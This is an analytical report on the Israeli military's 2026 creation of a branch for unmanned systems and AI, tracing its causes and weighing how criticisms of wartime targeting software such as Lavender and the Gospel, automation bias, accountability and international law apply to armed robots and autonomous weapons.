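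None of the first five battalions guards the Lebanese border, which is odd if Hezbollah is the main concern. The choice makes more sense as a response to smugglers, who fly weapons and drugs across the Egyptian and Jordanian borders on drones that carry dozens of kilograms. The battalions will also keep their existing duties. How much the corps helps troops in Lebanon will probably depend on the sixth battalion and on whether other infantry units get the training and equipment.

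The corps belongs to the ground forces, and The Jerusalem Post doesn't present it as part of Zamir's new branch. The two will still need some of the same things. Interceptor drones are also unmanned systems, and Military Intelligence, whose Unit 9900 flies drones for the ground forces, will probably help decide what the corps buys and how it fights.

### Two reasons to reorganise

By 2026 Israel's own drones had performed well enough that the air force wanted many more. It opened a squadron for a new version of the Heron that August, and Colonel K. told Ynet that she expected drones to account for "an increasingly significant share of operations". Meanwhile, Hezbollah's drones had wounded Israeli soldiers, even though Israel's army was among the world's most experienced users of drones.

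Officials and reporters have linked both experiences to changes in the IDF. According to CTech's report of the senior official's briefing, the IDF set up its AI division in December 2025 as part of the lessons of the June war with Iran, but the report doesn't specify whether those lessons came from successes or failures. The division is also responsible for combat robotics, according to Ynet. Ynet's *Reshaping the IDF* describes plans from 2025 to strengthen the attack-drone units by reorganising them, and to add an air-defence brigade because systems such as Iron Dome had become too complex for the existing command. The Jerusalem Post gives the threat from enemy drones as the reason for the new corps, though it doesn't quote Lotan saying so.

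The drones' success in Iran is a good reason to buy more of them but a weaker reason to move them to a new organisation. The air force got them to Iran within months under the existing structure, and Colonel K. credited cooperation between branches and industry. The military's vulnerability to small drones is a stronger argument for change, because no existing command fully covers the problem. The air force is responsible for air defence, but small drones fly below the airspace it was built to watch, and they hit infantry who had little training in stopping them.

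The attack from inside Iran also gave Israel reason to worry about its own territory. In October 2026 Defence Minister Israel Katz moved to ban fibre-optic drones and drones controlled through a SIM card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Katz to bar fiber-optic, SIM-operated drones from Israel amid rising threats*. The reasons included drone attacks, attempts to harm senior officials and organised crime. A pilot abroad can steer a SIM-controlled drone over the mobile network, so an enemy could smuggle one into Israel, leave it near an air base and launch it later, much as the Mossad had done in Iran.

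## From the war to the order of September 2026

### A border guarded by machines

Small drones had already helped an enemy break into Israel on 7 October 2023. The border with Gaza was then among the most automated in the world. Israel had finished a 65 km barrier there in December 2021 for about 3.5 billion shekels. It combined a high steel fence and an underground wall with radars, cameras, tunnel sensors and machine guns on towers. Soldiers in control rooms watched the video and could fire the guns from there.

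Hamas attacked these systems first. Its drones dropped explosives on observation towers, communications masts and gun positions, while rockets drove soldiers into shelters. Hamas didn't need to destroy every weapon, because operators couldn't aim the guns without the cameras. Its fighters then used explosives and bulldozers to open the fence in dozens of places. They overran the nearby bases, including the control room at Nahal Oz and the headquarters of the division responsible for defending the area.

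The IDF published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025. They put most of the blame on senior officers' years-long belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. A military official told AP that the army had planned for a raid at up to eight points on the border, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The inquiries also faulted the army for relying on the barrier and early warning, with too few troops behind them.

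Technology was only part of the failure. In the preceding months, lookouts using the cameras saw Hamas rehearsing and reported it, but their superiors dismissed the reports. The barrier did more damage by making it seem safe to keep few soldiers at the border, so hardly anyone was there to take over when the machines stopped working.

Ehud Barak, who became chief of staff in 1991, wanted a "small and smart" army. On 2 December 2026 Zamir said that Israel "needs to be both a large and smart military", The Jerusalem Post reports. This sounds like a reply to Barak's slogan and to the thinly held border, but the newspaper doesn't connect the remark with the inquiries. The link is clearer in a July speech described in JNS's *Zamir: IDF to finalize new AI, drone, robotics unit structure* (2026). Zamir called the lessons of 7 October and of the 1,000 days of war since then the military's "operational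 compass", and said that the IDF was hovering at the minimum size it needed.

### A ministry office and a five-year plan

Zamir was promoting unmanned systems before he commanded the IDF. He was director general of the defence ministry when it set up its AI and Autonomy Administration in January 2025. Greenberg quotes him as promising fewer casualties, a faster pace of operations and better use of resources. Officials also hoped to reduce the manpower and money that Israel's wars required. Zamir said that soldiers and autonomous systems would fight in "integrated teams". He made much the same case for the new branch twenty months later.

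Zamir became chief of staff in March 2025, after Herzi Halevi resigned over the failures of 7 October. The ministry and the IDF did not conclude independently that they needed a new body for AI and robots, since Zamir was behind both decisions.

On 12 January 2026 Zamir presented Hoshen, the IDF's force-building plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan has 12 main efforts, each under a major general, and is named after the biblical high priest's breastplate, which had 12 stones. Levaton reports in *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* that the planners drew on the inquiries into 7 October, a postwar assessment of the IDF, government instructions and Zamir's view of future threats. The IDF will revise the plan every year as it learns more from the war.

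The first effort on the list is to look after soldiers worn out by two years of fighting. Others concern munitions, damaged equipment, border fortifications and air defence. Greater use of robots and AI is listed under preparing for the future. The Jerusalem Post adds that robots are to work with troops or independently, and that the IDF wants to use AI in all its operations and in its management and will keep investing in larger data centres.

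The government told the IDF to plan on 350 billion shekels (about $111 billion) over ten years. The Jerusalem Post reports that half of this is for new technology and for making Israel less dependent on foreign weapons. That half averages 17.5 billion shekels a year. None of the published accounts gives the share for unmanned systems, but it could be small. The army's 2026 tender for 12,000 attack drones would cost 240 to 300 million shekels at the reported prices, less than 2% of the yearly average.

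Israel Hayom's *IDF unveils plan to prepare for future wars* reports that in January the IDF had already decided that space required "an organizational change". The article lists robotics and autonomy among the plan's subjects but mentions no such change for them. A month earlier, the IDF had set up an AI division, also responsible for combat robotics, in its communications and cyber defence directorate. The IDF therefore probably decided to create the larger branch for robots later, during the first half of 2026.

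The planners were due to finish Hoshen by 1 April, and the IDF was to begin carrying it out after Passover, which ended on 8 April. But Israel was at war with Iran from 28 February until a ceasefire on 8 April, and Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones appeared in March. War had already disrupted Aviv Kochavi's multi-year plan and kept Halevi from introducing his own. The IDF still went ahead with Hoshen and was setting up new units under it by October.

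### From a corps to a branch

On 29 June 2026, Zamir first said that the IDF would create a "robotics and drones corps", according to a headline on the Israeli news site Walla. The headline doesn't mention AI. Nine days later, at the National Security College, he said the military would soon finalise a new General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI. JNS reports that he wanted the IDF to lead the world in unmanned systems, for attack as well as defence.

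On 3 August Zamir discussed the subject with the General Staff for about three and a half hours. Walla first reported the discussion two days later, and The Jerusalem Post published an account in English. Zamir argued that decisions made years earlier had shaped today's army, so the IDF had to plan at least three years ahead. He thought it should establish a branch for autonomous systems. The generals also discussed classified matters that neither outlet could describe.

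The decisions that came out concerned existing units. The IDF would expand its Multidimensional Unit, an experimental combat force that tests advanced weapons, to serve as a "technological engine" for the whole military. The robotics unit in the Technology and Logistics Directorate received orders to buy more equipment and to work with the defence ministry on faster development. The Jerusalem Post doesn't mention any plan to move either unit into the new branch, though both might have seemed obvious candidates.

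The same meeting showed that much of the IDF's expansion is conventional. Since taking office, Zamir has bought armoured vehicles on a large scale, sped up tank production and created reserve brigades. The IDF formed a new division, the 38th, in 2026. It had also set up a combat engineering battalion in the Givati Brigade and was working with the ministry on deals for fighter aircraft and attack helicopters. Most of the units and purchases in The Jerusalem Post's account are crewed, although Walla's headline was about the robots.

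Zamir signed the order creating the branch in the week before 8 September, NEWSru.co.il reports. He announced it that day in a speech at a graduation ceremony for naval officers, where he also said that a new submarine, the *Drakon*, would arrive soon.

Walla's wording suggests that the plan grew over the summer. In June Walla used the Hebrew word *hayil* (corps), which in the IDF usually means a professional body within a larger service, such as the armoured corps, and is normally headed by a brigadier general. In August and September it used *zroa* (arm), the term for the air force, navy and ground forces, each headed by a major general. However, NEWSru.co.il's Russian term is closer to "corps", and the English word "branch" could mean either. The IDF hasn't announced the commander's rank, so the change may only reflect how headline writers understood the plan.

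### What the IDF has and hasn't disclosed

According to CTech, the branch will develop robots for land, air and sea, and the navy will also acquire autonomous systems that work on and below the surface. NEWSru.co.il reports that the branch is supposed to speed up both the development of such systems and their introduction into service. Zamir said the branch would be responsible for this "rapidly developing field", according to The Times of Israel's *Zamir says IDF to open new ‘unmanned systems and AI’ branch* (2026).

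"Responsible" could mean at least two things. The new branch could work like the Israeli air force, which trains and equips its squadrons and also sends them into battle. It would then have its own fleet and operators. Or it could work like the ground forces command, which mostly trains and equips units that the regional commands then use in war. It would then write requirements, train people and supply robots that infantry and engineers operate. The September reports mainly use the verbs "develop" and "oversee", which suggests the second model, but the IDF hasn't confirmed either.

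The IDF has also not announced:

- who will command the branch, and at what rank;
- how many people it will have, and whether they will be new or come from other units;
- its budget, or its share of the Hoshen money;
- whether it will take over the air force's large drones, Unit 9900's drones, the ground forces' robots or the AI division;
- whether it will have any authority over the Gospel, Lavender or other targeting software;
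- which of its systems, if any, will select and attack targets without a person's approval;
- how it will divide research and purchasing with the ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration.

The IDF has said much more about its smaller space unit than about the robotics and AI branch. *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the unit has a place in the Planning Directorate and a list of duties, and that the IDF has chosen a brigadier general to lead it and two officers to head its departments. The missing details about the robotics and AI branch may therefore reflect unfinished decisions as well as normal military secrecy. Moving the large drones to the branch, for example, would mean taking aircraft and trained crews from the air force, which would have good reason to object.

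### October to December 2026

The space appointments came out of a meeting that Zamir chaired on 19 October. Ben Kimon's English article also reports that the army was establishing a "robotics brigade". This is almost certainly the robotics division in the Depth Command that his Hebrew report describes, because the Hebrew word *hativa* can mean either a combat brigade or a staff division. The English article also calls the space unit a brigade, though it is clearly a staff body. Readers of the English version could easily mistake what may be a staff office for a combat force of a few thousand soldiers.

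Oddly, the IDF set up a robotics division outside the new branch six weeks after announcing it. Perhaps the division will be an early part of the branch or one of its customers. The Depth Command has its own reasons to want robotics experts, because it plans operations far from Israel, and the attack from inside Iran showed how useful hidden drones could be in such operations.

On 2 November the General Staff and the army's brigade commanders attended a forum on AI at the IDF's new communications and technology campus in Be'er Sheva. According to The Yeshiva World, speakers showed them how AI could be built into defensive and offensive systems, analyse information and speed up decisions. Zamir warned that commanders who couldn't make full use of technology would fail their missions. He also said that the IDF has a duty to be a world leader in absorbing new capabilities, according to Hatoni's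 (2026) *AI changes the battlefield in the fastest, deepest and most dramatic way in history*, a Hebrew report on the speech.

The Yeshiva World lists two more bodies in the communications and cyber defence directorate, an AI division and a spectrum division. If CTech is right, the AI division had existed since December 2025. The spectrum division presumably deals with radio frequencies, which armies need to steer drones and to jam them. Meanwhile, the ground forces were forming their two specialised battalions in the Golani and Nahal brigades and planning a separate corps against low-flying drones. By late autumn, at least five parts of the IDF had or were planning a new unit for robots, drones or AI, and the new branch was supposed to bring this work together.

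On 2 December Zamir and Amir Baram, his successor as the ministry's director general, spoke at a defence technology conference in Tel Aviv. Zamir referred to the new branches for AI, robotics and space as already announced, and said more about the future of the space branch. Baram predicted that "all wars may be led by robots in 10 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. He gave no evidence, and "led" could mean anything from driving at the front of a column to making the decisions.

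As of 5 December, no news outlet appears to have reported that the branch had opened. On 2 December, Sky News Arabia was still describing efforts to create it. The IDF could still meet its Hanukkah date, because the holiday lasts until 12 December. It began on a Friday evening, at the start of the Sabbath, when the IDF was unlikely to hold a public ceremony. CTech gave the deadline as "by early December", which leaves less time.

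### Zamir's reasons and the wartime record

Zamir has given several reasons for unmanned systems and AI, some of them before he proposed the branch.

| Reason | When he gave it |
|---|---|
| Fewer soldiers will die | January 2025, September 2026 |
| The IDF can carry out more operations | January 2025, September 2026 |
| The IDF will use its resources better | January 2025 |
| The IDF must learn from 7 October and the war | July 2026 |
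| The battlefield is changing very quickly | September and November 2026 |
| AI is helping Israel's enemies to catch up | December 2026 |

The use of unmanned bulldozers in Gaza supports the first reason. But the second reason partly conflicts with it, because if machines lead commanders to order extra missions, some of those missions will also expose soldiers. The machines did allow the IDF to do more. Its drones hit hundreds of targets in Iran, and it used troop carriers loaded with explosives in Gaza City when it was short of large bombs.

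According to Walla's summary of the September speech, the purpose of the new branch is to save manpower. In 2025 the IDF told parliament that it was short of about 12,000 soldiers, some 7,000 of them combat troops. If it replaced the two-person crews of 1,000 armoured vehicles with one remote operator per vehicle, it would free 1,000 soldiers, minus the technicians needed to keep the controls and radio links working. If each operator could handle four vehicles, it would free 1,750, which is still only a quarter of the shortage of combat troops. So far the army has converted only several hundred troop carriers, and it doesn't expect to get many of them back.

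Zamir doesn't seem to expect machines to solve the shortage of soldiers soon. In the July speech in which he promised a structure for drones and AI, he also called for a significant expansion of the ranks and said that nobody should be exempt from service. This was presumably aimed at the ultra-Orthodox, most of whom don't serve. A new branch will also need its own officers, instructors and mechanics before it can reduce the number of people needed elsewhere.

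The lessons of 7 October are the most ambiguous of Zamir's reasons. The failure of the army's remotely fired guns could mean that it needs better machines or more soldiers, and he concludes that it needs both. Mobile robots would be harder for an enemy to find in advance than guns on fixed towers, which is a reasonable argument for them. But a robot with a distant operator depends on cameras and communications, as the border guns did. The attack is a stronger argument for the effort to defend against small drones, which helped to blind the border's defenders, and for keeping enough troops near the fence.

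The claim that the battlefield is changing fits the events of 2026 best. In January, the IDF apparently had no plan for a new corps. Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones wounded Israeli soldiers from the spring onwards, and Zamir called for a new corps in June. The timing suggests that the fighting in Lebanon and the performance of drones over Iran turned a general wish for more robots into a reorganisation. This evidence is only circumstantial, because no official has described how the decision was made.

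Three months after the order, Zamir warned at the conference that AI was "allowing our enemies to narrow" technological gaps that Israel had taken decades to establish. His speech covered more than the branch. Hezbollah has narrowed the gap in small drones, but with cheap drones that human pilots steer. This is a good reason to take unmanned systems seriously, but only weak evidence for his claim about AI. He may have had classified examples in mind.

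### Other causes

The war in Ukraine is an obvious influence, but neither Zamir nor Baram mentions it in the reported speeches. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Israel's planners would have known about both. The Ukrainian branch also has "unmanned systems" in its name, but the resemblance doesn't establish that Israel copied it. If the war in Ukraine had been the main cause, one might also expect Israel to have bought cheap attack drones in large numbers before 2025.

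Defence companies stood to gain from the new branch, because one branch that buys robots for the whole IDF would be easier to sell to than three services with separate requirements. Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026) reports that the December conference drew about 3,000 people and focused on the sector's growth and on record funding rounds by Israeli companies. Baram told them that Israel wanted more defence companies, more competition and faster purchasing, because slow bureaucracy was "a security risk". The ministry's wish to help the industry is well documented, but there is no evidence that companies proposed the branch or that Zamir created it for them.

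Baram gave another motive, saying that Israel had used up "a large part of our technological surprises" in three years of war and had to develop new ones. For example, Iran will now be looking for drones like those that Israeli agents hid there. This motive explains why Israel would spend more on research, but not why it needs a new branch, since the ministry's research directorate already exists to develop such technology.

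Money made the plans easier to carry out, but it may not have driven them. The ten-year framework predates the first announcement of the branch by about half a year, but if the IDF had simply been looking for ways to spend the money, the branch would probably have a published budget. A shortage of money could also have driven the plans. The Jerusalem Post notes that American aid will probably change after the current ten-year agreement, worth $38 billion, ends in 2028. Cheap Israeli-made drones would then look more attractive than American aircraft. Yet the air force still wants to buy more American F-35s and worries about whether it will have the money.

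On this evidence, the shortage of troops and the wish to protect them seem to be the oldest and steadiest causes. Officials already cited both in January 2025, before Hezbollah had used fibre-optic drones. The wars of 2026 probably explain why the IDF then chose a separate branch over another division in a directorate. Zamir also matters, since he founded the ministry's administration and then ordered the branch. Under a different chief of staff, the IDF would very likely still have bought more robots, but it might have left them with the existing services.

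### Was the targeting software a reason?

In the published statements, no official connects the Gospel and Lavender to the new branch for unmanned systems and AI. The reasons Zamir gave in July and September concern drones, robots and the soldiers who work with them. The first name reported for the new body, in June, did not mention AI, though Walla's headline may have shortened what he said.

At the November forum in Be'er Sheva, Zamir came closer than anyone else to citing the wartime use of targeting systems as a reason for the branch. He said AI would improve intelligence, decision-making and operations, which covers software that proposes targets but also translation, logistics and missile warnings. He didn't name a targeting system or cite its wartime results as a reason. A senior official linked the AI division to the lessons of the June 2025 war, but that division is a different unit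 from the branch.

The IDF might have reasons to stay silent about its targeting software. In November 2023 its spokesperson was still advertising how fast Habsora could produce targets, but since the reports on Lavender it has described these tools as aids for analysts. The branch also became public the week the IDF was responding to the film *NAZA*, when praising targeting software would have been awkward. So the software may have influenced Zamir's thinking even though he didn't mention it in his speeches. Commanders saw it as a success, which could have made them more willing to trust AI in general.

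That remains an inference, and a weaker one than the link to drones. Military Intelligence built the best-known targeting tools and used them throughout the war without needing a new branch, and as far as anyone has disclosed, it still runs them. The inference would be much stronger if the founding order moved engineers from Unit 8200 or gave the branch control of the target centre's software. If the order covers only vehicles, drones and the programs that steer them, the targeting software probably had little to do with the branch's founding.

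## Which criticisms of the earlier systems apply to the new branch

Most criticism of the IDF's wartime AI concerns software that advised people, who then used ordinary weapons. The new branch will be responsible for vehicles and aircraft, some of which will be armed. The table compares the main cases so far. A person chose or approved the target in every case, as far as anyone has disclosed.

| System | What it produced | Who made the lethal decision | Reported review time | How someone could catch an error | Evidence |
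|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Proposals of buildings and other sites | An analyst and an intelligence officer approved the target, a commander the strike | 3 minutes to 5 hours | Opening the intelligence behind the proposal | The IDF confirms the tool; accounts of the review conflict |
| Lavender | Scores for suspected fighters | Officers and commanders | About 20 seconds for junior suspects | Listening for a man's voice; reading the file | Six anonymous officers and a 2023 army lecture; the IDF disputes the officers' account |
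| Where's Daddy? | Alerts that a marked person was at home | Officers and commanders | Not known | Checking again just before the strike | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function |
| Transcription and translation | Searchable Hebrew text | Officers and commanders at later steps | Not known | An Arabic speaker listening to the call | Company data and officers' accounts |
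| Small armed drones | Live video for a soldier with a grenade or gun | The soldier or a commander | Not known | A longer look at the video | Soldiers and written reports for grenades; witnesses and medical scans for guns |
| Explosive troop carriers | Delivery of a large charge to a building | Commanders | Not known | Searching the building first | Wreckage and satellite images |
| SkEye on large drones | Alerts about possible missile launchers | The drone's operator | Under a minute | Looking at the video | The manufacturer's account |

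Only three rows have a review time. The figure for Lavender comes from one officer, B., who checked its suspects, and the figure for SkEye comes from one executive at the company that sells it. The range for the Gospel comes from The Washington Post, which also applied it to Lavender, contradicting B.'s account.

### Software, weapons and the line between them

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch analysed four Israeli digital tools: the Gospel, Lavender, Where's Daddy? and a system for monitoring the evacuation of northern Gaza. It concluded that none was an autonomous weapon, because each gave information to people who decided separately whether to attack. But it thought the tools shared some of the problems of autonomous weapons. Nobody can fully check how a machine-learning program produced its result, and people may rely on it too much because it seems accurate and unbiased.

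The evacuation monitor is the least known of the four. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers told journalists that these estimates influenced what the army could do in an area and which weapons it would use. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what seems to be data from this system in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census.

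With 2.3 million people in 620 blocks, the average block had about 3,700 residents. Even a correct estimate that three-quarters of them had left would not show whether a particular house was empty. The census would also have been out of date. If a population grows by 2.5% a year, a ten-year-old count is about a fifth too low. After Israel cut Gaza's electricity, a family whose phones had died would appear to have left.

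Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses a legal presumption. The law of war requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, while Lavender rates nearly everyone as suspicious to some degree. The organisation concludes that if soldiers act on these ratings without enough scrutiny and kill civilians, they violate the law of war and may commit war crimes. The conclusion is conditional because Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used each tool, or what other intelligence the army had.

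The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, makes the same distinction between software and weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it explains that an autonomous weapon reacts to what its sensors detect and compares it with a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. Whoever launched it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

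The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes decision-support software and drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. So the new branch could own thousands of robots, many of them sold as "autonomous", without owning any autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. It would allow others only where there are no civilians, with limits on their targets, area and running time, and with a human supervisor who can step in. The Harpy drone, which attacks radars, could probably meet these conditions in some places. A ground robot that picked out armed men in a Gaza street would fail at least two of them, because it would target people and civilians would be nearby.

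### Human review and automation bias

Critics argue that human approval of targets in Gaza was often a formality. When officers can approve thousands of targets in seconds, Ben Daniel writes, their approval "tells us remarkably little" about who is being killed and why. Israeli officials reply that the platforms only make recommendations and that commanders keep final authority over strikes, according to Autonomy Global's *New AI Division In IDF*, an article on a trade site. The IDF also says that several people must approve each target.

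Requiring several approvals helps only if the reviewers examine the evidence separately. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a mistake and work independently, one mistake in eight gets past all of them. If the second and third trust the first, half of mistakes do. The second case seems closer to how the Gospel was used, since the reports to commanders didn't mark which findings came from an algorithm.

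Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes this worse. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when the instruments contradicted it, although the researchers had told them the instruments were always correct.

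Students in a simulator have less training than intelligence officers and much less at stake, but related experiments found the same tendency in professional pilots. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to. If that holds for soldiers, the branch could reduce the problem by training its operators well. But training has limits, because some of a program's errors are very convincing, as in the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

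Automation bias explains less about Lavender than critics sometimes suggest. B. knew that his review added nothing. Better training would not have helped him because, according to the officers, the army didn't expect them to look at the evidence.

The criticism that human review is nominal applies less when a soldier steers an armed drone by hand. Unlike an analyst reading a file, the operator sees the target at the moment of the attack and can hold fire if a child comes into view. This protects civilians only if the operator wants to avoid hitting them, as the soldiers' accounts of grenade attacks in Gaza show.

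The criticism becomes stronger again when one person supervises many drones. If each of ten drones proposes a target every five minutes, the operator has 30 seconds for each proposal. With 15 drones, this falls to 20 seconds, the same time B. spent on each suspect. The IDF is short of soldiers, so it has a strong reason to assign more drones to each operator.

Weapons of this kind have already killed people by mistake. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly identified both jets as missiles, and the crews had little time to question the identification.

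With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews the individual target. The ICRC argues that a commander must then judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for a ten-minute search for radars over open sea, but in a city the commander would have to foresee which fighters might surrender, which cars might carry families and who might pick up a dead fighter's rifle. The worry that human judgement has become nominal therefore applies more strongly to such weapons than it did to Lavender.

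### Errors at scale

A mistaken assumption in a program can affect everyone in a database, far more people than an analyst would harm by misreading one file. This is the main reason a small error rate in Lavender mattered so much. Ben Daniel argues more broadly that accuracy can increase harm by making force easier to justify. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more precise, they killed more people who were not the intended targets. If so, precision probably wasn't the only cause, since the number and kind of strikes also changed.

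Opinio Juris' *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), an Israeli perspective published on an international law blog, accepts that AI tools can improve existing military capabilities while raising serious legal and moral questions. Defenders of these tools can point out that analysts also make mistakes, especially when tired, angry or short of time. Software errors are consistent, so engineers who find one can correct it everywhere at once. But this advantage depends on somebody looking for the errors, and the New York Times found that the army routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes.

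An armed machine can make only a limited number of attacks. The Lavender database could mark 37,000 people with almost no extra work for each one, whereas a drone with one grenade can attack only once before it has to return. The total number of mistakes could therefore be smaller, even if a larger share of the attacks were wrong.

For example, suppose a program marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. If reviewers catch half of these errors and the army attacks everyone else, it makes 950 attacks, of which 50, or about 5%, are mistakes. If 200 autonomous drones use an equally inaccurate program without reviewers and each attacks once, they make only 20 mistakes, but that is 10% of their attacks.

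Drones of the same model also tend to fail together. If the program mistakes a man carrying a metal pipe for a man carrying a rocket launcher, every drone in the swarm will do the same, possibly within minutes. Engineers could correct the software only after the attack. So the criticism holds for a small number of autonomous machines and grows stronger as they become cheap and numerous. It applies much less to the 12,000 attack drones that the army sought in 2026, because pilots will fly those by hand and will at least make different mistakes from one another.

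The limit on numbers could also matter less if, as Zamir expects, unmanned systems lead to more operations. A machine that makes half as many errors per mission will make more errors in total if commanders order three times as many missions.

### Responsibility

*The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy West Point, asks who should answer for an attack on an AI-produced target that seriously harms civilians. It also asks how anyone can justify trusting a conclusion they cannot explain. Human Rights Watch warns that such systems lack the documentation needed to assign responsibility.

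Legal responsibility is clearer than these questions imply. Israel is responsible as a state for what its forces do, whatever software they use. The commander who orders a strike must judge whether it is lawful and, as the ICRC argues, remains accountable for that judgement. +972 Magazine, an outlet highly critical of the IDF, also puts the main responsibility on people. Its article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* points to officials who lowered the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. The people who signed those orders can be identified without explaining how any algorithm works.

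AI makes it harder to hold an individual responsible for a mistaken strike. A court would usually have to find that the person meant to attack civilians or knowingly took that risk. An analyst who accepted a wrong recommendation may have done neither, and the engineer who trained the program may never have heard of the victim. This problem existed before AI, because an officer can also act in good faith on an informant's wrong report. Software makes it worse by spreading the work that leads to a strike among more people.

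Remote control makes it easier to trace responsibility for a drone attack. One soldier steers the drone, and a commander probably gives the order. If the army keeps the video, an investigator can see what they saw and needs little knowledge of computing.

An autonomous weapon widens the accountability gap more than Lavender did. With Lavender, an officer at least approved a particular name, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves an area, a time and a kind of target. If the weapon hits an ambulance, the commander can truthfully say that nobody chose to hit it. If Unit 8200 supplied the training images, the new branch wrote the recognition software and an infantry company launched the drone, each could blame the other two. The ICRC's paper expressly leaves accountability outside its scope.

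Autonomy Global expects the IDF's AI division to strengthen testing, standards and oversight by bringing AI work into a single organisation. The new branch could do the same if it had to certify every armed machine and keep records of each software version. But the IDF hasn't said that either body has such a duty, and a branch that also wants to put machines into service quickly would have a reason to approve its own products.

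### Secrecy

Critics also object that outsiders cannot test the IDF's claims about its software, an objection RUSI raised about Lavender. Some of the little direct evidence, such as the population data on the evacuation website, became public only by accident.

Armies have a good reason to hide the clues these systems use, because a fighter who learns that changing phones raises his score can keep the same phone. But this doesn't justify hiding the results. The IDF could publish the share of proposals that analysts rejected, or the number of strikes it later found to be mistaken, without telling Hamas how to avoid detection. It could also let outside experts with security clearances inspect the systems.

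Secrecy about the branch may be slightly easier to overcome than secrecy about earlier systems such as Lavender. Machines leave physical evidence, such as the wrecked troop carriers in Gaza City, while a house bombed because of Lavender looks like any other bombed house.

Investigators can tell from wreckage which machine made an attack, but rarely who or what selected the target. The same drone might wait for an operator's order one day and attack by itself the next, depending on a software setting. Investigators would need the drone's internal records, which only the IDF would have. The criticism of secrecy is therefore as strong as before on the question that matters most for an autonomous weapon, which is who or what selected the target.

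### What UN bodies have concluded

UN bodies have criticised Israel's use of AI, though their statements add little new evidence about how the systems work. According to Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024), UN experts deplored the use of AI to commit crimes against humanity in Gaza. In their own statement, from April 2024, the experts were more careful, referring to "purported" AI and focusing on the destruction of homes. Such experts advise the UN Human Rights Council independently and don't speak for the UN as a whole.

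In November 2024 a UN committee that investigates Israeli practices in the occupied territories concluded that Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, together with heavy bombs, showed disregard for its duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Israel doesn't cooperate with the committee, so the committee could not inspect the software or question its users. The finding deserves some weight as a legal assessment, but it doesn't independently confirm the press reports on Lavender.

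The UN's general statements are more relevant to the new branch. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a ban on machines that can kill without human involvement (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They said the autonomous targeting of humans was a moral line states should not cross, and asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

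### Israel's legal position

Israel accepts that the law of war applies to new technology, but has stayed out of several treaties that would restrict its weapons or expose its soldiers to prosecution. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions or the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. It signed the International Criminal Court's founding treaty but told the UN in 2002 that it would not ratify. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza anyway because Palestine is a member, but Israel contests that claim to jurisdiction.

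Israel signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in 2024. Global Voices contrasts this with Israel's conduct in Gaza, but the treaty excludes national defence, so it would not restrict the IDF's targeting software or the new branch.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Israel isn't bound by it, but Israeli officials have said that military lawyers review new weapons. The results of these reviews are secret. It isn't clear whether a review would cover a program like Lavender, which is not a weapon, or how the lawyers would treat a drone whose software changes after they have approved it. An update could alter which objects the drone recognises as targets.

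In the international talks, Israel has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law is sufficient. It has also said that human judgement will be part of any process involving autonomous weapons, but it includes the judgement that people exercise while they develop, test and approve a weapon. A machine could therefore meet that standard without anyone approving the individual target, as long as engineers and lawyers had thought carefully about the weapon and a commander had decided to launch it. The ICRC, by contrast, wants people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force itself.

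Israel abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. Neither resolution would have bound it.

### The Geneva talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years preparing elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

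*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon similarly to the ICRC, and its definition would also leave out Lavender.

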